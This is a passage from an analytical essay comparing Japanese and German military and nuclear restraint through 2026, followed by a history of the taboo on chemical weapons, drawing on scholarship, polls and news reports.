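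Days later the foreign minister, Okada Katsuya, told a Diet committee that if Japan's security ever depended on a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed ship, the government of the day would have to stake its political life on the decision and explain it to the public. The disarmament campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *非核三原則と原潜*, notes that Takaichi Sanae, who became prime minister in October 2025, has repeatedly endorsed this answer.

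In 1992 the Diet allowed the forces to join United Nations peacekeeping, and they went to Cambodia. Japanese troops abroad built roads, supplied drinking water and monitored elections, and they could use their weapons only to protect themselves. In 2014 Abe Shinzō's cabinet announced that the constitution permitted a limited form of collective self-defence, which means using force to help an ally under attack. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's own legal office, had said the opposite for decades. The Diet passed the necessary laws in 2015 while crowds protested outside. In December 2022 Kishida Fumio's government decided to acquire "counterstrike" missiles that could hit bases on an enemy's territory.

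Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, describes voters who broadly support the defence build-up but don't share the LDP's wish to amend Article 9. In the Japanese original of the essay, *日本の憲法論議*, he finds that in several of these episodes many people objected before a change, but opinion moved towards accepting it once the government had made it. He recalls that in 1968 the constitutional lawyer Kobayashi Naoki worried less about an amendment than about Article 9 staying on paper but becoming a dead letter as the public got used to a growing military.

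### A norm, or a convenient alliance

Peter Katzenstein and Thomas Berger explain Japan's restraint mainly by norms. Both start from the failure of realists' prediction that a rich Japan would become a great military power. Kenneth Waltz, for example, wrote in 1993 that it would soon have nuclear weapons. Katzenstein notes that Japan's security policy changed little after the mid-1970s, even though its standing in the world changed a good deal. He attributes this to a widespread belief that violence brings no benefit and to an idea of Japan as a peaceful trading state. That idea prevailed in the political disputes of the 1950s, and officials then built it into institutions. Berger puts more weight on the lessons the Japanese drew from defeat.

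Jennifer Lind doubts that Japan was so restrained. In *Pacifism or Passing the Buck?* (2004), she measured total defense spending and concluded that Japan was among the world's foremost military powers. She describes its policy as buck-passing, in which a state leaves the burden of containing a rival to its ally. She argues that Japan did as little as it safely could, and did more when threats grew or the United States seemed less dependable. Miyashita accepts that Japan was not weak, but replies that it spent far less than expected for an economy of its size.

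Miyashita's own objection to the norm-based account is that defeat doesn't usually make countries pacifist. France after Napoleon and Italy after the Second World War did not become pacifist, at least not to the same degree as Japan. Japan also didn't choose the most pacifist policy available, since the Socialists advocated unarmed neutrality for most of the Cold War and never won a majority. Miyashita concludes that antimilitarism lasted largely because Japan was at peace and most Japanese thought the alliance helped to keep it that way. The Socialists' later history fits this. When their leader, Murayama Tomiichi, became prime minister in 1994, in coalition with the LDP, the party accepted both the Self-Defense Forces and the treaty, though perhaps only for the sake of holding office.

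Miyashita explains well why Japan could show restraint without putting its security at risk. He is less convincing about the form that restraint took, because nothing in the alliance required Japan to send soldiers abroad under rules that tightly restricted when they could shoot.

Izumikawa (2010), in *Explaining Japanese Antimilitarism*, combines the two approaches. He attributes antimilitarism to pacifism, "antitraditionalism" and fear of entrapment. Antitraditionalism is roughly the suspicion that conservatives who want a stronger military also want to bring back prewar values. Entrapment here means the alliance dragging Japan into an American war. Kishi's treaty aroused all three in 1960. He thinks the three together can explain both why Japan long refused a military role overseas and why it took on more of one from the late 1990s.

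None of these scholars was writing about the 2020s, but their arguments imply different outcomes if American protection becomes doubtful and Japan has more to gain from arming. Lind's account implies a fairly quick build-up to fill whatever gap the Americans leave. Miyashita's implies that public opinion should shift as well, because people would no longer feel protected by the alliance. Katzenstein and Berger would expect slower change, in small steps that leaders justify in the old antimilitarist language. But even Berger thinks that without the American guarantee Japan would probably have had to build much stronger forces, including nuclear ones.

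Izumikawa's factors could have opposite effects. An ally that may not defend Japan is less likely to drag it into a war, unless that ally is erratic enough to abandon Japan in one crisis and entangle it in another. A nationalist prime minister, however, could revive the suspicion of prewar values. Japan might then arm to defend itself but still refuse to fight beside the Americans elsewhere.

### The test of 2025 and 2026

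In October 2025 Komeito, a cautious Buddhist-backed party, left its long coalition with the LDP, and the more hawkish Japan Innovation Party (JIP) replaced it. *【連載】安保３文書改定 日本堅守の盾（中）* (Kubota, 2026) reports that the new partners agreed to speed up the deployment of long-range missiles and to pursue missile-carrying submarines with "next-generation" propulsion, a phrase that avoids the word "nuclear". They also agreed to review Japan's three main security documents, which brought the revision forward from about 2027 to the end of 2026, and to set up a council to draft an amendment to Article 9.

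The LDP then won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats on 8 February 2026, the first time since the war that one party had won two-thirds of that house, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi to push constitutional reform with new supermajority in Diet*. A Mainichi Shimbun survey of the winners found that about 76% wanted to write the Self-Defense Forces into Article 9 and another 7% wanted to make them a regular military, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *마이니치 “중의원 의원 83%가 평화헌법 개정에 찬성* reports. After the 2024 election, the figures were 51% and 2%. Public opinion moved much less in that time, so most of the change among lawmakers came from who won the seats.

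In April the government allowed exports of lethal weapons in principle, including fighter jets and destroyers. It has since considered cutting a reference to the non-nuclear principles from the preamble to the export rules. A former LDP minister objected that the reference had never obstructed a sale and that removing it could do more harm than good, according to UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules*, which relays the Japan Times. A government source told the Asahi Shimbun that the preamble dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer suited the policy of expanding exports, according to *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state agency. If the source is right, this restraint depended more on Komeito than on the LDP's own convictions.

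Japan's security spending reached 2% of national output in fiscal 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *اليابان تدرس توسيع مفهوم الإنفاق الأمني*, citing the Japan Times. That measure includes the coast guard and some public works, so the like-for-like figure is not quite double the old 1% ceiling. The draft budget for 2026 allocates 10.6 trillion yen to security, of which 8.8 trillion is for defence itself.

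| Limit | Origin | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No troops overseas | 1954 | Peacekeeping since 1992, under narrow rules |
| No nuclear weapons made, held or let in | 1967 | In force, with an emergency exception under consideration |
| No arms exports | 1967 and 1976 | Lethal exports allowed in principle since April |
| No collective self-defence | Official view until 2014 | Limited right since 2014 |
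| Defence spending under 1% | 1976 | Security spending at 2%, on a wider definition |
| No long-range strike weapons | Long-standing policy | Deployment of long-range missiles under way |

Amending the text has proved harder than any of this. Takaichi told the LDP in April that she wanted a proposal "in sight" by its next annual convention, which the party has since moved to February 2027. But the coalition has no majority in the upper house, and its parties disagree about what to propose. The LDP would keep both paragraphs and add a clause on the Self-Defense Forces, while the JIP would delete the second paragraph and establish a national defence force. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) found little progress by November.

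The non-nuclear principles may change sooner, because a cabinet can change them without a referendum. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), the government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency while keeping the three principles, and was leaning towards writing the substance of Okada's answer into the security documents. One reason is that the United States expects to deploy a nuclear-armed cruise missile after 2032 on submarines that could call at Yokosuka.

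The politics of the proposal show that the principles still have some influence. The LDP did not mention them in its June recommendations, while the JIP called in its own for a "realistic review" of the ban on letting nuclear weapons in. According to the Mainichi Shimbun, the prime minister's office had asked the JIP to go further. A JIP source said there were things the LDP "just can't bring itself to say" (English from Xinhua, *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review*, 2026). Kawasaki, in *核兵器禁止条約への参加こそ、非核三原則を守る道*, objects that one cabinet should not change a policy that the Diet has affirmed unanimously since 1971.

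Support for keeping the principles was 69% in an Asahi survey in August 2025 and 59% in a survey by the broadcaster NHK a year later, according to *Nhiều bài toán khi Nhật muốn nới lỏng*, a roundup in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ. A Nikkei poll in December 2025 found only 46% for keeping them and 39% for a review. The questions probably differed too much for the polls to show a trend.

As of 3 December 2026, the nuclear exception was still a plan because the government had not adopted the new security documents. It intended to do so by the end of the year. Kubota reports in *新しい戦い方で変わる防衛、「ＡＩ・データ主権」に課題* that the finance ministry wanted to spend between 50 and 60 trillion yen on defence over five years, while some in the LDP wanted 70 to 80 trillion. The existing plan provides about 43 trillion, according to UA.News' *Japan's ruling parties begin security document update talks*.

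The events of these two years fit Lind and Miyashita's arguments fairly well. China, Russia and North Korea are expanding their nuclear arsenals, and doubts about the Trump administration have added to the Japanese debate, as Tuổi Trẻ's *Hơn 50 năm tuân thủ 3 nguyên tắc phi hạt nhân* reports, citing Reuters. Japan has dropped or weakened several old limits as the danger has grown, but it hasn't tried to replace the American guarantee. The planned exception would allow American nuclear weapons into Japan, and Takaichi has ruled out both Japanese nuclear weapons and a sharing arrangement. In an interview with Kubota, *「米軍有事来援ない」を前提に*, the retired general Yano Yoshiaki says Japan should plan for a war in which no American ground troops come, and should seriously consider its own nuclear weapons. The interview shows that people in Japan now argue for this openly, but it is not government policy.

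The government's approach looks more like what Katzenstein and Berger would expect, since it keeps the three principles by name and borrows the exception from an opponent's answer in 2010. The fear of entrapment that Izumikawa describes may also still influence Japan's decisions. President Trump asked Japan to send naval forces to the Strait of Hormuz, and Takaichi declined on constitutional grounds, according to National Herald's *Protests erupt as Japan weighs move away from pacifist constitution*. She may have believed the legal argument or found it a convenient way to refuse an ally.

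Izumikawa's account seems to fit best, but this is weak evidence for it, because an account with three causes can fit more outcomes. The test is also poor because the threat from China, the reliability of the United States and the LDP's coalition partner all changed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

### What the public accepted

The Yomiuri Shimbun's postal survey of March and April 2026 separates the parts of Article 9. Asia Today's *日국민 개헌 찬성 57%…요미우리 여론조사* gives the results, from 2,030 respondents:

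| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Change paragraph 1, which renounces war | 17% | 80% |
| Change paragraph 2, which bans armed forces | 47% | 48% |
| Keep both and add a clause on the Self-Defense Forces | 60% | 35% |

Sakaiya reports that respondents to the same survey also chose among three ways of dealing with Article 9 in future. Of these respondents, 43% preferred to keep handling it through interpretation, 38% wanted to amend it because interpretation had reached its limits, and only 12% wanted to observe it strictly. But 60% would accept the LDP's clause. Even if everyone who chose amendment or none of the three options accepted it, at least 15% of respondents must have accepted it after choosing one of the other two. They apparently don't mind an amendment but see no need for one. In a separate 2022 survey, 78% of respondents already considered the Self-Defense Forces constitutional.

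Few people seem to want an amendment urgently, either. Sakaiya contrasts the 60% with a survey by the Asahi Shimbun and the University of Tokyo, in which only 1% named the constitution as their top political priority. The Straits Times' *Over 70% say first-ever constitutional change in Japan needs broad consensus* reports a poll by the Kyodo news agency in which 50% supported changing Article 9, 48% opposed it, and 73% wanted a broad consensus that included cautious parties.

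Sakaiya infers that reluctance to amend the article does not reflect devotion to it. In his earlier survey, most respondents thought the government should adapt policy to circumstances without being tied to the constitution's wording. This weakens the hope that the text itself would restrain a government. He suggests that an amendment could even strengthen restraint if it defined what the forces may do and who controls them, though the LDP's proposal is not mainly about that.

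He may underrate how much antimilitarism remains. Four in five respondents want to keep the renunciation of war, and many of those who told Kyodo they opposed amendment said the constitution had kept the peace. An estimated 50,000 people demonstrated in Tokyo in May. Governments that reinterpret the article also have to argue each time that the new step is consistent with the old rule, which has probably slowed them down. Acceptance after the fact doesn't always mean agreement, since people may stop fighting a decision they can't reverse.

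On this evidence, most Japanese have internalized the rejection of aggressive war, and many are also comfortable working around the rest of the article. Few still support the literal ban on armed forces. A referendum on the LDP's version would add little evidence, because voters could keep every existing word of Article 9 and still approve the forces it appears to forbid.

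## West Germany's renunciation of weapons of mass destruction

Before West Germany began to rearm in the 1950s, with its allies' encouragement, it promised them that it would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons in its territory. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer made this promise at a conference in London on 3 October 1954. Later treaties widened it into a ban on owning or controlling such weapons. Most of the history concerns nuclear weapons, because those were the ones German leaders were tempted to acquire.

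### What Adenauer promised

West Germany's declaration is narrower than people tend to remember. It mentions only manufacture, and only "in its territory", so it does not forbid West Germany to buy a bomb or help pay for one that another country builds. German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) introduces it more broadly, as a renunciation of the "development, production, and use" of atomic weapons.

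Adenauer also gave up making long-range and guided missiles, some naval mines, larger warships and strategic bombers. The Western European Union, the defence organisation that oversaw the agreement, could relax these limits by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander recommended it. That procedure did not cover atomic, biological and chemical weapons, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard (1961).

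A British government paper held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, tries to explain the words "in its territory". Adenauer had told the conference that he would renounce manufacture "quite voluntarily", without mentioning territory. Officials added the phrase when they drafted the declaration, and the paper does not establish why. The officials were working from an abandoned treaty for a European army, which would have restricted arms production in "strategically exposed" areas, and West Germany had no land outside Europe. Probably nobody meant to leave a loophole. The wording also left less room than it seems to, because, according to the paper, West German forces could not have acquired nuclear weapons from abroad without the allies' unanimous consent.

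The declaration was part of the bargain by which West Germany recovered most of its sovereignty and joined NATO. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that nobody had pressed Adenauer to make it (Hansard, 1954), which may be true of the wording. Adenauer thought of it as a temporary measure until Germany had regained its international standing, according to *No, Germany is not getting the Bomb. Why should it?* (Rombach, 2025). When President Kennedy asked him in November 1961 whether he stood by it, he said yes, as long as circumstances remained unchanged.

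### Ways round the promise

In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that America's most senior officer wanted to cut the army sharply. The Eisenhower administration was already relying more on nuclear weapons and less on costly troops, and Adenauer feared that American forces would leave Germany. That autumn he wrote that they would be gone within three or at most four years. In October he made Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, minister of defence.

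At a press conference in February 1957, Adenauer raised the possibility that France and Germany could produce nuclear weapons together on French soil, which the declaration did not rule out. By December, West Germany, France and Italy had begun a joint arms project. The Wilson Center's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960), an Italian file, contains progress reports on this project, and its catalogue entry refers to "co-owned nuclear weapons". The three countries' allies knew little about the project. In February 1958, the French ambassador in London reported to Paris that a British diplomat was still asking which arms the agreement covered (Chauvel, *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau*, 1958).

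Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France that June and ended the nuclear project. This French decision stopped West Germany's most serious attempt to get the bomb before American pressure or German opinion could.

The next idea was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with multinational crews and nuclear missiles. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose was to make Germans less likely to press for their own nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. A Soviet diplomat responded to this argument that the fleet would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease". France opposed the fleet, Britain was unenthusiastic, and President Johnson's administration quietly gave it up in late 1964 and early 1965. This removed a major obstacle to a treaty with the Soviet Union against the spread of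 nuclear weapons.

### From manufacture to possession

West German leaders did not want the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper, they objected because they were reluctant to give up access to atomic weapons "for all time" with no progress on reunification in return. An American diplomat found no supporter of the treaty among the 50 or 60 most senior politicians and officials, although a national bomb was not at issue (Wilson Center, *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*). Kurt Kiesinger, chancellor from 1966, never approved the treaty. Willy Brandt's government signed it in November 1969, soon after he replaced Kiesinger, and it came into force for West Germany in 1975.

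In 1990 the two German states and the four wartime Allies negotiated the Two Plus Four Treaty, which set the terms of unification. In Article 3 the two German governments reaffirmed their renunciation and applied it to the united country.

| Commitment | What Germany gave up | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, 1954 | Making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on its territory | Acquiring them abroad, if the allies agreed |
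| Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed 1969, in force 1975 | Making, receiving or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons | Hosting American weapons, or leaving the treaty on three months' notice |
| Two Plus Four Treaty, 1990 | Making, possessing or controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Hosting American weapons |

The last column matters because Germany's defence has always included nuclear weapons. George McGhee, the American ambassador in the 1960s, called it "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world" because of the American weapons deployed there (National Security Archive). About 20 American bombs remain at Büchel air base, and German aircraft would carry them in a war, according to *Germany and nuclear deterrence*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. This arrangement is an example of extended deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed state promises to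 defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

### The case for coercion

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that US protection alone did not stop West Germany from pursuing the bomb, and that the United States also had to threaten to withdraw that protection. In his theory, an ally in a dangerous place wants both a guarantee and a weapon of its own, because it can't be sure that its protector will still be there in ten years. The protector therefore threatens to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promises to stay if it doesn't. The threat works if the ally depends heavily on the protector for its defence, as West Germany did.

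In support, Gerzhoy finds that 12 of 27 American allies and clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Miller (2016) points out in *Article Review 50* that some of them, including West Germany and South Korea, hosted large numbers of American troops and nuclear weapons. If reassurance were enough, it should have kept these countries from seeking their own.

The record also contains threats. Kennedy told the British defence minister in September 1962 that if Germany started a nuclear weapons programme, the United States "might even have to 'haul out'" of Europe. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, warned Rainer Barzel, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament, that a German bomb would tear the alliance apart and that Germany might be destroyed in the aftermath. Gerzhoy relies heavily on the second conversation to explain why West Germany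 accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

It is harder to show that the threats changed anyone's decision. Kennedy was speaking to a British minister, not a German one. Barzel's memorandum to Kiesinger about his talk with Rostow left the warning out. West German leaders had decided against a national bomb by then, and American intelligence had found no sign of plans for one in June 1963. Kiesinger never signed the treaty. Brandt did, but he had his own reason, which was to improve relations with the Soviet bloc.

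American leverage was also weaker than West Germany's dependence suggests. In the 1960s Washington tied its troop numbers to German purchases of American weapons, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement Bonn paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion due under it. The Americans could not easily withdraw their troops, because that would have weakened NATO against the Soviet Union and perhaps given Germans a better reason to want the bomb. Jonas Schneider, who debated the case with Gerzhoy in *Correspondence* (2016), points out that the Johnson administration chose patience and friendly persuasion over ruthlessness.

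Miller finds Gerzhoy's account convincing but wonders why West Germany didn't see the pressure coming. He tentatively suggests that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s. He notes that West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when Johnson dropped the shared fleet, which suggests that reassurance mattered as well as threats.

Gerzhoy is probably right that dependence on the United States ruled out a national bomb, but he seems to give too much weight to particular warnings. West German officials could work out for themselves what might happen if the Americans left, so explicit threats may have been largely unnecessary. The expected punishment, pS in the inequality from the first section, could be high even when nobody had mentioned it. But an unspoken threat leaves little trace in the files, so it is difficult to prove or disprove.

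### Scientists and protesters

Some Germans rejected nuclear weapons well before their government did. In 1955 a NATO exercise called Carte Blanche simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties, and the results caused a public outcry when they appeared. In April 1957 eighteen leading scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, published the Göttingen declaration. They said that a small country like West Germany would be safest if it voluntarily gave up nuclear weapons, and that none of them would help to make, test or use one. Their refusal mattered in practice because a national programme would have needed people like Heisenberg, who had been a key figure in Nazi Germany's atomic project.

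The following spring, parliament voted to equip the armed forces with modern weapons, which could include nuclear ones. Social Democrats, trade unionists and church figures organised protests against "atomic death", and more than 100,000 people gathered in Hamburg. But Adenauer had won an absolute majority in September 1957, only months after the Göttingen declaration, and he didn't give way. His forces got aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, though the United States kept custody of the warheads. Mass protests in the autumn of 1983 also failed to stop the arrival of new American Pershing II missiles.

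Both movements failed to achieve their immediate aims, and both mainly opposed weapons that Americans would control, so they should not be credited with stopping a German bomb. They probably raised D, the political damage a government would suffer at home for any new nuclear policy. They also helped create the Greens, a party that would punish a government for such a policy and that entered the federal parliament in 1983.

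Most of West Germany's political leaders were coerced into restraint before they believed in it, unlike the scientists and protesters. The allies had restricted West Germany in 1954, and in the late 1960s its leading politicians still disliked the idea of renouncing the weapons permanently. Support for renunciation seems to have spread among them only after a treaty bound them to it. Even the 1990 pledge doesn't prove that they had come to believe in it, because Germany needed the wartime Allies' consent to unite and could hardly have obtained it while asking for nuclear weapons.

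### Civilian power and its tests

The political scientist Hanns Maull gave the best-known account of what German leaders came to believe. Around 1990 he called West Germany and Japan "civilian powers", states that prefer law, alliances and economic means, and use force only with others and as a last resort. In *Noch Zivilmacht?* ("Still a civilian power?"), Maull (2025) sums up the German version in three maxims: never again, never alone, and diplomacy instead of force. "Never again" means rejecting everything Nazism stood for, and "never alone" means acting through alliances and European institutions.

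Maull insists that West Germany's renunciation was never pacifism. In 1990 the country had the largest conventional forces in Europe apart from the Soviet Union's and spent 2.8% of its output on defence. But those forces were entirely integrated into NATO and could not fight a war on their own. West Germany provided them in exchange for American nuclear protection.

The maxims conflicted in Kosovo in 1999. Serbian forces were driving out ethnic Albanians, and NATO bombed without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Avoiding war would have meant helping neither Germany's allies nor the victims. The governing coalition of Social Democrats and Greens sent German aircraft, and Joschka Fischer, the Green foreign minister, appealed to the memory of Auschwitz to justify taking part. Germany later supplied 8,500 soldiers to the peacekeeping force.

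In 2003 the same coalition refused to join the American invasion of Iraq. Maull considers this consistent with civilian power and right in retrospect. The refusal also did Germany less harm than it might have, because France took the same position. In March 2011 a different government abstained when the Security Council authorised force in Libya. This time Germany broke with the United States, France and Britain and voted with Russia and China, so it avoided using force but came close to acting alone.

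Germany fought in one war, refused to join a major ally in another, and stayed out of a third against the wishes of its main partners. A theory that fits all three decisions doesn't predict much. Maull partly concedes this, writing that the role has to be interpreted and can't make clear what to do in a particular case. The theory is more useful for explaining how German governments had to justify their decisions. Each time, they had to show that their choice was faithful to the lessons of the past, as Japanese governments had to with Article 9.

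Falling defence budgets are also poor evidence that German governments objected to armed force, because with the Soviet Union gone, a government with no such objection could have made the same cuts to save money. According to figures Maull cites, spending fell from 2.64% of output in 1988 to 1.07% in 2005, and had recovered to only 1.52% by 2023. Maull argues that governments relied on economic strength, misread Russia and let the army decay, which may have encouraged Vladimir Putin to attack Ukraine in 2022.

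### Rearmament since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Germany a strong reason to arm. Within days Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of 100 billion euros for the armed forces. The government then ordered American F-35 aircraft, some of them to carry the bombs at Büchel. Parts of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party had opposed buying aircraft for this purpose. OSW notes that without new aircraft Germany would gradually have dropped out of nuclear sharing.

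In March 2025 parliament changed the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the limit on borrowing. Germany is building up a permanent brigade in Lithuania, its first such deployment abroad since the Second World War. Under a service law in force since January 2026, 18-year-old men must answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. Service is still voluntary, but parliament could vote for compulsory call-up if too few people volunteer.

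Public opinion has moved with the government. In *The Berlin Pulse 2025/26* (2025), a survey by the Hamburg foundation Körber-Stiftung, 72% of respondents supported the government's plan to double defence spending over ten years, and 56% favoured sending German soldiers to a European peacekeeping force in Ukraine if the war ended by agreement. But 61% still rejected a German military leadership role in Europe.

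Maull argues that the conditions that made civilian power possible have collapsed, with Russia at war in Europe and the United States under Donald Trump turning away from its alliances. He still thinks civilian power is the best role available, because he sees it as closely tied to Germany's identity as a liberal democracy. He wants Germany to take the word "power" seriously, rebuild its military strength and put the European order first, without giving up on the Americans. A sceptic could object that almost any military build-up would then fit the role. Maull's own maxims suggest a limit, since an army that could fight without allies would break the second one. So far, the new forces are intended for NATO.

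### The ban on a national bomb

Nuclear policy has changed too, but toward sharing another country's weapons. Badalassi and Gloriant, two historians of Franco-German relations, write that nuclear questions became taboo between Bonn and Paris in the 1960s. In August 2025 the offices of the French president and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, opened a formal dialogue on them. OSW expected it to cover allied participation in French nuclear exercises and short deployments of French nuclear-armed aircraft to allied bases. Merz has said that any arrangement must complement NATO's and respect Germany's treaty obligations. France insists on keeping sole control of its weapons, so Germany would not gain nuclear weapons of its own.

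Rombach reports that Merz has also firmly ruled out a German nuclear weapon, and OSW found support for one only among some members of the far-right Alternative for Germany. Most polls also show more opposition than support, but the margins vary widely.

| Survey | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Körber, November 2025 | Germany has its own nuclear weapons | 82% against |
| Poll cited by Rombach | Germany has its own nuclear weapons | 72% against |
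| YouGov, 2025 | Germany starts its own weapons programme | 49% against, 34% for |
| Körber, November 2025 | Germany seeks French and British nuclear protection | 75% for |
| Forsa, reported by OSW | Europe develops its own nuclear deterrent | 64% for |

Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, cites another survey in which Germans split evenly on whether the country needs its own nuclear weapons, but adds that others still show a majority against. Wording and method probably explain part of the spread. But with estimates of opposition ranging from about half to 82%, the 82% figure alone isn't reliable proof of a taboo. In the poll that found 72% against, 44% of respondents aged 18 to 24 were in favour, while 91% of those aged 45 to 54 were opposed.

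The debate has also become more open. Around 2000 the political scientist Harald Müller remarked that the question of whether Germany should reconsider its renunciation came up mostly outside the country. By early 2026 Frank Pieper, a serving brigadier general and director of strategy at the armed forces' staff college, was saying publicly that Germany needed its own tactical nuclear weapons. Payne still doubts that Germany will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty under present conditions.

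Even so, the narrow ban has held much better than the broader reluctance to arm. Since 2022 Germany has reversed its policy on military spending and lifted its old limits on borrowing for it, but it has not begun a nuclear weapons programme. One reason is that the ban has a clear boundary. Building even a small part of a bomb for military use would break a treaty, whereas a government can raise the defence budget a little each year without ever openly renouncing restraint. Germany could also get more protection from France or the United States without crossing that boundary, but nobody else could supply the troops and tanks it lacked.

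The arguments that Germans make against a bomb are largely about its consequences. Rombach warns that Russia might attack a German programme before it produced a weapon, that NATO would suffer, and that Turkey, Poland or South Korea might follow. Müller called the renunciation a condition of Germany's own security. These are good reasons, but they depend on circumstances that can change. Only 35% of Körber's respondents thought Germany could still rely on the American nuclear umbrella. OSW thinks German policy could shift if the Americans withdrew it, or if the non-proliferation regime eroded and Europe offered no alternative. Germany could then probably build a weapon within a few years, although it would also need missiles to deliver it. In 1956 a newspaper report of American troop cuts prompted Adenauer to seek a bomb in France, but he was not bound by the later treaties and did not face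 an electorate that had opposed one for decades.

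## The taboo on chemical weapons

West Germany's 1954 pledge also covered chemical weapons, but that part caused far less argument. By then most governments treated poison gas differently from other weapons, although Germany had begun large-scale gas warfare less than forty years earlier.

The rule against chemical weapons predates the First World War, in which it failed. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such projectiles at the time. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, voted against the ban, partly because he couldn't see why choking men with gas was worse than torpedoing a ship at night and drowning several hundred sailors.

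In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, in Belgium. Germany could say that a cylinder was not a projectile, and that France had already used tear gas. Britain retaliated with chlorine that September, and both sides went on to use phosgene and mustard gas. *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (Masterson, 2021) attributes about 90,000 of the war's casualties to gas, but that is the usual estimate for deaths alone. Gas injured more than a million others.

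The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. Many states reserved the right to reply in kind, or to use gas against countries outside the Protocol, so for them it amounted to a promise not to use gas first against other members. The Protocol had no inspectors, covered only wars between states, and did not bind the United States until 1975.

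### Why gas and not high explosive

Gas was not obviously crueller than the other weapons of the First World War. It killed about 2% of the American soldiers it injured, while bullets and shells killed about a quarter of those they hit. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had fought in the trenches, argued in 1925 that gas was the more humane weapon.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that gas became a separate moral category largely through historical accident, beginning with the Hague declaration. Governments usually argue about a weapon after armies have found a use for it, when generals will defend it. But they banned gas shells before anyone had much interest in keeping them, so when gas warfare began, people could already accuse each other of breaking a rule.

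The drafters of the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make poison gas on the ground that its use was already prohibited, and later treaties borrowed their wording. American chemical manufacturers, who wanted tariffs against German competitors, advertised gas as a weapon that could decide the next war and unintentionally frightened people into wanting a ban. The delegates at Geneva in 1925 had come to regulate the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting gas, but countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them at the mercy of those that had one, so the conference settled on a ban on use instead.

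Price also thinks the rule gained strength because following it became a mark of status. The Hague conferences made rules for "civilized" nations, and refraining from gas became one sign of being civilized. But European governments objected less when the victims were people they considered uncivilized. The same standard later worked against poorer countries, whose chemical weapons Western officials called "the poor man's atom bomb".

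His history explains well why governments drew the line between gas and high explosive, but less well why they kept to it when a war was going badly. An explanation based on accidents also predicts little. And gas may owe some of its bad reputation to a much older rule against poison, which the 1899 conference wrote into its regulations on land warfare.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

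No army used lethal gas on a large scale on Europe's battlefields between 1939 and 1945, though both sides had plenty of it. The drawbacks of gas may partly explain this. It depended on the wind, masks protected against most of it, and it slowed any army that had to cross contaminated ground. But commanders could still think of situations in which it would be useful. Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in 1940. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces in Normandy, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have defeated the landing.

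Fear of retaliation, R in the inequality from the first section, explains more. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using gas against Germany and told them that moral objections were absurd. They advised against it, mainly because it would hinder the Allied armies and provoke reprisals against British civilians. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Germany had nerve agents and the Allies did not, but in 1943 an adviser wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Moral aversion to gas can hardly explain German restraint, because the German state was murdering enormous numbers of people in gas chambers.

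The pattern of use elsewhere also fits retaliation:

| Possible user and target | Could the target reply in kind? | Large-scale use of lethal gas |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | Yes |
| Germany and the Western Allies, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | Hardly | No |
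| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | Yes |

Japan carried out between 375 and 2,000 chemical attacks in China that killed tens of thousands of people, according to CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*. The Allies prosecuted no Japanese official for these attacks.

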